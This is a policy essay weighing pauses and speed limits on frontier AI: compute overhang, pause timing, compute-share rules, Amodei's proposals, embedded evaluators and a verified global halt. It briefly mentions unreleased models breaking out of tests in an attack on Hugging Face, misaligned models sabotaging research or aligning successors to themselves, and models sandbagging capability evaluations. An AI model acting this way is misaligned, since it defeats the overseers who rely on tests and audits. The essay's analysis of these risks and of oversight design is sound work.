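In *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of a 2023 debate, Scott Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent. Without AI, he thought there was a more than 50 percent chance that humanity would be dead or in severe decline within a century. Spread evenly, 50 percent a century is about 0.7 percent a year, so a two-year pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI from 20 percent to below about 19 percent. The required reduction is probably smaller, because Alexander expects the other dangers to take generations to become critical. On the same estimates, never building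 AI would be more dangerous than building it.

### Would progress jump when a pause ended?

A pause in training wouldn't stop chipmakers from producing more and better chips. When the pause ended, developers could use all the computing power they had accumulated, known as a compute overhang. Astral Codex Ten describes the fear that AI would then make "one giant jump" instead of improving gradually. That would give developers less chance to find and fix problems in weaker models first. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher quoted in the post, adds that countries outside the pause would be catching up, which would create pressure to lift it quickly rather than in stages.

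In Gan's scenario, progress is much faster after a pause than before it, but it still takes months. Compute doubles every six months, so a company has four times as much after a year's pause, which Gan assumes doubles the speed of its research. If the pause comes at the start, the company then makes 18 months' worth of progress in about 11 months and finishes only five months late. If research speed rose in direct proportion to compute, that progress would take about nine months by the same formula.

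These figures assume that a pause would not change how many chips companies buy. That is probably true of a short pause, because companies have already signed large computing contracts. Anthropic also says that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity, so customers could use some of the new chips. But Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A long ban on training would remove much of the reason for that spending, so the overhang would probably grow quickly at first, then more slowly as companies cancelled or postponed new data centres.

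Faster progress after a pause isn't necessarily more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. The company waits with a fairly safe model and later spends less time with dangerous ones, which removes about seven times as much state hazard as the wait adds. This result assumes that doubling the speed of progress doubles the danger (ζ = 1). If it more than doubles the danger, the rush after a pause could cancel the benefit.

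Belrose and Alexander think a rush after a pause would raise the risk, because problems are easier to find when each model is only a little stronger than the last, and a rush would leave researchers less time with each one. But every model would still arrive later than without the pause, so researchers would have had more time in total. Whether the extra time makes up for the rush depends on how much researchers can learn from older models.

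The extra chips could also make development safer. Gan's learn-first plan relies on the same growth in compute that creates the overhang, but uses most of the new chips for safety research and keeps capability research at its original pace. A government could prevent a jump by limiting research compute when it lifted the pause. Belrose's point about political pressure is the best objection, since a government that ended a pause because a rival was catching up would be unlikely to accept a new limit.

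### Rushing to beat the limit

The prospect of a slowdown can also speed up AI development. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn described a similar problem in climate policy, which he called the "green paradox". Oil producers who expect heavy carbon taxes may sell more oil now, while it is still profitable. An AI company that expects a ban on large training runs next year has a reason to start one this year. Its incentive could be stronger than the oil producer's, because whoever has the best model when the pause begins may keep that lead until it ends.

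Companies can't get many more chips at short notice, but they can shift chips from serving customers to research. In Gan's scenario, raising the share of compute for capability research from 50 to 95 percent makes research about 38 percent faster. Six months' notice of a pause would then allow roughly two extra months of progress. That would cancel most of a three-month pause but only a small part of a year-long one.

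A government could reduce the rush before a limit by giving little notice and applying the limit to training runs already under way. Short notice hurt Sri Lanka's farmers, who had nine days to replace their pesticides and fertilisers, but stopping a training run doesn't threaten the food supply. Keeping the possibility of a limit secret is harder, because every frontier company has known since Amodei's September essay that one might be coming.

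An expected limit could also discourage AI development. Oil producers already own their oil, whereas an AI company that wants to train much larger models has to build data centres first. Investors may not pay for a data centre if they think the government will forbid its main use. A limit expected within months is therefore more likely to cause a rush than one expected in five years.

### Should a pause come early or late?

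Amodei complained that nobody knew how to use a pause in 2023, which in Gan's formula means that m was low. Researchers had little to learn from the models of the time, so most of the extra months would have been wasted.

Some participants in the 2023 debate preferred what Astral Codex Ten calls a "surgical pause". Developers would continue until AI was about to become dangerous, so that safety researchers had the most advanced models to study. They would then pause for almost as long as their lead over less careful rivals lasted. But developers may not recognise the right moment to pause or know how long their lead is.

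Gan's results mostly favour pausing early. On the standard assumptions, a year's pause works best at the start of the 18 months. If compute moves from capability research to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent. A later pause is clearly better only when stronger models make safety research much more productive and lessons from weaker models lose much of their value. When Gan triples the productivity of safety research by the end of the 18 months and lets half the early knowledge become useless, the best time to start moves to month nine. Even then, waiting for the best moment lowers the risk only from 30 to 27 percent.

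Bostrom finds that it is often best to develop AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying a superhuman system, because safety research advances especially fast at the start of the pause. Research stays fast for about another year, after which the benefits of waiting usually no longer outweigh the downsides.

The two models differ on how dangerous a system is before deployment. In Bostrom's basic model, the AI risk comes at launch, so researchers can study the system safely beforehand. In Gan's scenario, a company that stopped just before the end would face about a 45 percent chance of catastrophe in the next month from state hazard alone. The attack on Hugging Face supports Gan, since the models that broke out of their tests were unreleased. A late pause makes sense only if researchers can contain the system they are studying.

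An early pause has political and strategic drawbacks that Gan's comparison of start dates leaves out. A country that uses up its lead now can't use it again when the models are more dangerous. Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to support another. His argument was stronger in 2023, when researchers had less to study. If a pause produced better safety tests or a working system of outside evaluators, it might be easier to win support for a second one.

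### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, feared that governments would find a pause hard to end. His examples, as Astral Codex Ten summarises them, include the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, bans on some kinds of genetic engineering, and regulation so strict that companies almost stopped building nuclear plants. Germany's 2011 nuclear closures began as a three-month moratorium.

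A pause can end when it depends on a task that officials can complete. The US government lifted its pause on funding for risky virus experiments after three years, once it had written new review rules. But a pause that continues until developers prove their AI is safe might never end, because nobody knows whether such a proof is possible.

Barnett expects an indefinite pause either to collapse, releasing a large compute overhang, or to require increasingly harsh enforcement. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers, so governments would have to restrict more and more of them. Alexander thinks it is silly to worry that this would lead to a world dictatorship, since treaties usually fail because governments don't sign or enforce them. He also doubts that a pause could last forever. In a forecasting tool that predicted transformative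 AI in 2040, even drastic limits on computing power delayed it only to 2070. But he admits he could be wrong, since people a century ago wouldn't have believed California could almost stop building houses.

The harm from a permanent ban depends partly on how far ahead people look. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, permanently stopping technology makes an eventual catastrophe certain, though it could be very far off. If the risk without further progress were 0.1 percent a year, it would add up to about 10 percent over a century. Someone who cared only about the next hundred years might prefer that to a 20 percent risk from AI. Someone who cared about the next hundred thousand years could accept a delay of decades to make AI safer, but not a permanent ban.

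## Restrictions that lower both risks

A risk-superior measure reduces one risk without increasing another. Airbags that adjust to the passenger's size, for example, protect children without making adults less safe. A slowdown in frontier AI development would be risk-superior if it made loss of control less likely without giving the lead to less careful developers or other countries, or depriving people of the protective tools they need. It would also have to reduce the danger from future models by more than the delay increased it.

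The AI Futures Project has proposed four limits for the US government to set. The group drew them up in about a week and calls them tentative. All four would bind every American frontier company, so a careless company couldn't overtake a careful one without breaking the law. The limits differ in how much they would help foreign rivals, how much they would delay protection, and how easily companies could cheat.

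### A pause that keeps existing models running

The simplest limit is a temporary ban on improving any frontier model, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Hospitals and security teams would keep the models they already use, and auditors would only have to check what the chips are doing.

Companies could still stockpile training data for when the pause ends, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. The rule also leaves no compute for safety research, because auditors would find it hard to tell safety experiments from capability experiments. In Gan's scenario, a one-month pause at the start removes less than a quarter as much danger if all compute goes to serving customers as it does if the compute for capability research moves to safety research. The AI Futures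 Project sees this pause as a stopgap until companies can resume training under another limit.

### Fixed shares of compute

Under the second proposal, companies would use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. That leaves 5 percent for making models stronger. The group assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities, by about as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on making models stronger.

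If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a company that now spends half its compute on capability research would slow to about 45 percent of its present speed. If half of China's speed depends on American progress, a six-month American lead would then last about 22 months.

Requiring companies to publish the research they do with their safety compute solves the problem of telling safety research from capability research, because a company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the full cost and share the results with every competitor. But if companies had to publish everything, they might keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project proposes letting companies withhold code that reveals a model's design, and starting with about 5 percent of compute reserved for safety research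 while auditors work out the exceptions to the publication rule.

A company could cheat on the customer share by paying an outside firm to run its models, generate training data and sell the data back. It could also train on its customers' conversations. The proposal bans both and relies on auditors and whistleblowers to catch violations.

The government would also measure capabilities, to see whether the shares were slowing progress as intended. Companies might respond by training their models to do badly on the tests. Evaluators could expose this by training a copy of the model on similar tasks and seeing whether hidden abilities appear.

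### Older models for AI research

The third proposal lets companies use AI in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. If a new model is misaligned, it could not sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals until those nine months had passed. The public would also get each model before the company could use it to help build the next one. People who doubt that AI speeds up AI research have little reason to object, because if they are right, the rule will hardly slow anyone down.

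Auditors would have to review records of each model's work and decide whether that work counts as AI research. If the law exempted safety work, companies could relabel capability work as safety. The AI Futures Project suggests exempting only published safety research.

Selling the newest model could also let Chinese researchers use it to build their own next model months before the American company that trained it is allowed to do the same. The company could refuse requests for this kind of help, but they often look like ordinary programming.

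### A cap on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project would prefer to directly limit each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Several outside organisations would estimate that chance over a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. A company might have to stay below 1 percent a month.

This would reward companies for using safer methods, even if those methods were ten times less efficient, and for withdrawing a model caught trying to align its successor to itself. Companies could move faster when they had good evidence of safety.

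A 1 percent monthly risk is very high. The group notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month, their combined risk would be about 42 percent over 18 months, and about 60 percent if the cap stretched development to 30 months. Keeping the total near 40 percent over 30 months would require a cap below 0.6 percent. A monthly cap therefore needs a limit on total risk as well.

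Nobody can check the estimates against a record of past catastrophes, so companies will press assessors for low numbers. A government could also use high numbers to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder to do with a rule about chips. This concern is plausible because staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, nominally an independent division, have been reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

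| Limit | Other developers | Other countries | Forgone protection | Effects of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, with all compute for customers | Binds all US companies | Uses up the US lead fastest | Stronger defensive models come later | Little safety research |
| Fixed shares of compute | Binds all US companies | Lead shrinks slowly, but rivals can read the published research | Stronger models come later | Adds time mostly early, while models are weaker |
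| Older models for AI research | Binds all US companies | Rivals may use the newest models first | Small, since new models can go on sale | Adds time mostly late |
| Monthly risk cap | Fair only if assessors are | Rivals catch up at the most dangerous stage | Small for models that assessors consider safe | Adds time where assessors see most danger |

The AI Futures Project prefers to gain time late in development, when models are most dangerous and can help with safety research. But in Gan's simulations, the two rules that slowed a leader late raised total risk if a follower kept racing. The AI Futures Project also says that extra time at lower capability levels may be better when rivals can easily steal or distil models. Late limits therefore make the most sense if China slows down too or is far behind.

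### What Amodei's law would require

Amodei's legislative principles combine a speed limit with several kinds of inspection. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, describe what they would require:

- Companies assess the risks every time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
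- Government agencies or licensed testers examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They also stage attacks to see whether thieves could steal the weights. The government can block a release or an internal training run, but has to follow a defined procedure.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A significantly stronger model has to wait before it may help to improve future models.
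- The government blocks models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Risk assessments and evaluators alone wouldn't slow a race, as Gan found for audits. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days would. It works like the AI Futures Project's rule on older models, which sets nine months. Anthropic's 14-day version exempts safety and security work, according to Parekh. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports Amodei's view that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. That is true, but two weeks leaves little time to discover that a model is hiding something.

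The capability thresholds resemble the monthly risk cap, but a regulator would have to judge whether safeguards match a model's abilities instead of estimating the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI's leaders proposed similar thresholds a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, and said they had taken a step similar to Anthropic's training delay with their own next flagship model. A common rule is more plausible when two competitors ask for it, but neither can force other companies to follow it. Stanton reports that Amodei thinks a single company's defection could put the public at risk even if all the others operate safely.

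### Evaluators who can't say stop

Each of these limits depends on someone who can see what companies are doing. Amodei's September essay compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert at the University of Wyoming, thinks the comparison fails. In 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story, Hill points out that bank supervisors can halt a line of business, limit a bank's growth or close it, while the evaluators could only investigate and report. She adds that if companies choose their own evaluators and may ignore them, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department.

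In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) expects money to corrupt the evaluators even if they start out independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. If Anthropic's funders instead pay the evaluators as much as its staff, the evaluators will depend on the people they are supposed to check.

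Amodei's November proposal addresses part of this by giving the government power to block training and releases, but it doesn't settle who pays the evaluators. A public agency could pay them from a levy on all frontier companies, which would at least prevent a company from choosing its own inspector. The AI Futures Project also suggests using AI systems as auditors, since operators can wipe an AI's memory after it examines a company's secrets. But an AI auditor could share the flaws of the models it inspects.

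Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor with authority to stop a system, and want companies to use or test that authority before anyone relies on it. They also want companies to publish how long each system takes to build and to check. If a company builds a model in two months and outsiders need four to examine it, the outsiders fall further behind with every release. Regulators could use this comparison to justify a particular speed limit without relying on anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction.

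### Security first, and limits that can loosen

A company that improves its security before it trains a stronger model protects its lead while it waits. Anthropic is trying this with the model it has postponed to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the extra time is for protecting the weights and improving alignment, and that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

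This does well on all four tests if the security work succeeds. It keeps a dangerous model away from criminals and foreign spies, and customers keep the models they have. The count of fixed issues doesn't show how hard the weights are to steal, so simulated attacks are a better measure. Better security also does nothing to stop distillation.

A government could also promise to loosen its limit if a rival came close. The promise protects the lead and gives the rival a reason for restraint, since racing would end a slowdown that benefits the rival. However, the promise depends on good intelligence about the rival's progress. Suppose again that America leads by six months and half of China's speed depends on American progress, and that Washington plans to lift the limit when the lead falls to three months. If the limit holds American development to half speed, that happens after 12 months. If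 Washington finds out four months late, the lead is down to two months. Under a full halt, the lead reaches three months after six months, and the same delay leaves a lead of one month.

A mild limit is therefore easier to reverse in time. Reversing it also requires chips and staff that companies can quickly move back to research, but those spare chips are the compute overhang that could make progress abrupt. American companies would have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress, so someone else should decide when China has come close.

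### Building the capacity to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that the government should put off heavy restrictions but spend almost without limit on its ability to impose them well. They want strong regulatory agencies with flexible powers and good information about what companies are building. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will start too late.

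They argue against acting early on the grounds that governments are bad at predicting technology and slow to correct bad rules. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home taping of music that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would make catastrophe less likely in the long run, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research.

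Their plan creates hardly any substitute risk, because taxpayers bear most of the cost and developers barely slow down. For the same reason, it does little about the target risk until the government uses its new powers. Winter and Bullock accept that serious regulation could become necessary once dire risks appear. They published their essay in April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face, so a reader could accept their whole argument and conclude that serious regulation is now necessary.

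Trials would build the same capacity and give some protection in the meantime. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a 5 to 20 percent share for published safety research. Auditors would then learn what goes wrong before the government needs a stricter limit.

### Would pacing protect the leading companies?

Karpf calls Amodei's plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". If the law requires tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, its competitors have to pay for changes that Anthropic doesn't need to make. Hill similarly says that constant supervision is expensive for banks, and that large banks can absorb the cost more easily than small ones.

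Amodei's reply rests partly on how the rules are designed. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh, so a small newcomer would face none of them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the law shouldn't shield companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

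This doesn't remove the barrier for a challenger about to reach the frontier, and some designs would raise it. A new company with few customers couldn't spend 70 percent of its compute on serving them, so that rule needs an exemption for newcomers. An established company might exploit the exemption through a subsidiary. A halt would go further and freeze the current ranking.

Leading companies may also profit from a slowdown. In Gan's model, the shared rule that maximises their combined profits allows almost no capability research, because such a strict limit removes both the danger and the expense of competing. A cartel and a safety regulator could ask for the same limit, so we can't judge it by who supports it.

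Higher prices would be a drawback of the policy rather than a substitute risk. If a few companies gained lasting control over the most powerful technology, that would be a substitute risk, and a reason to pair any speed limit with competition law and an expiry date.

### A verified global halt

If every country stopped frontier AI development and each could confirm that the others had, no careless developer or foreign rival could take the lead. The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement to do this could delay development by years and potentially decades, compared with about a year if the United States slowed down alone.

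Verification would have to work against governments as well as companies. The group thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough within the United States. But a government could tamper with its own data centres, so inspectors would need devices that monitor traffic between chips, or hardware changes that let chips run finished models but not train new ones. They would also have to find undeclared data centres, known as "dark compute". If countries reached an agreement before these tools were ready, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while, which would also take existing defensive models offline.

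PauseAI thinks large projects would be hard to keep secret, because they need special buildings and enormous amounts of energy, and because a few friendly governments control the supply of chips. Chip smuggling to China suggests that this control is incomplete. PauseAI also admits that it would be harder to stop people from improving algorithms, and better algorithms let smaller computers train dangerous models.

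*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records an informal debate with antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, who doubts that any ban on training would hold for more than three or four years. That figure is a guess, but cheating on an AI ban is more tempting than cheating on a nuclear weapons ban. A country gains little from a secret nuclear weapon, because a weapon deters only enemies who know about it, while a secret AI model is useful every day. Antra also expects a ban to scatter chips onto the black market.

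Enforcement creates dangers of its own. PauseAI would impose economic sanctions on countries that broke the treaty, and accepts that "military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases". Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war that killed millions, so a halt might replace one catastrophic risk with another even if nobody built a dangerous model.

Governments might also refuse to let foreign inspectors into military sites. If they exempted their armed forces, the most secretive organisations would continue developing frontier AI, possibly for combat. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree in 1987, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But missiles are easier for inspectors to count than copies of a model's weights, which fit on ordinary storage devices.

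If enforcement grew ever harsher, as Matthew Barnett fears, an agency that could inspect every large computer might abuse its power. PauseAI answers that it doesn't want a single organisation to develop AI, and that its ban covers only the largest general models. This would limit the agency's power at first. But PauseAI also wants someone to approve selected training runs for safety research, and that approver would decide who may work at the frontier.

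The compute overhang that worries Nora Belrose would grow the longer a halt lasted. In a passage PauseAI quotes, Belrose calculates that if chip performance per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, AI systems will be at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. PauseAI would therefore restrict chip improvements too, and would keep the halt in place until people knew how to build safe AI.

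That works only if governments end the halt on purpose. If the agreement collapses, nobody will wait for proof of safety. The AI Futures Project favours an international agreement but concedes that one could leave more "dry tinder", meaning computing power that allows a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves. It has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each side destroy the other's chips. This might deter a country from breaking the agreement, but a false alarm could lead one side to destroy hospital systems and cyber defences along with the research clusters.

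Whether a halt is worth the gamble depends on how likely catastrophe is without one. Suppose a halt that holds lowers the chance of catastrophe to 10 percent, and one that collapses raises it to 60 percent. If the chance without a halt is 40 percent, a halt is worth trying as long as it is more than 40 percent likely to hold. If the chance without a halt is 20 percent, it has to be more than 80 percent likely to hold. Antra similarly concludes that only someone very pessimistic about what happens without a halt should accept these odds.

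Governments can make restrictions more likely to work before they commit to any. They could develop monitoring devices, test them in their own data centres and keep a register of large chip purchases, all without slowing any developer. PauseAI warns that a weakly enforced international pause could be worse than none, which is a good reason to have inspectors ready before a pause begins.
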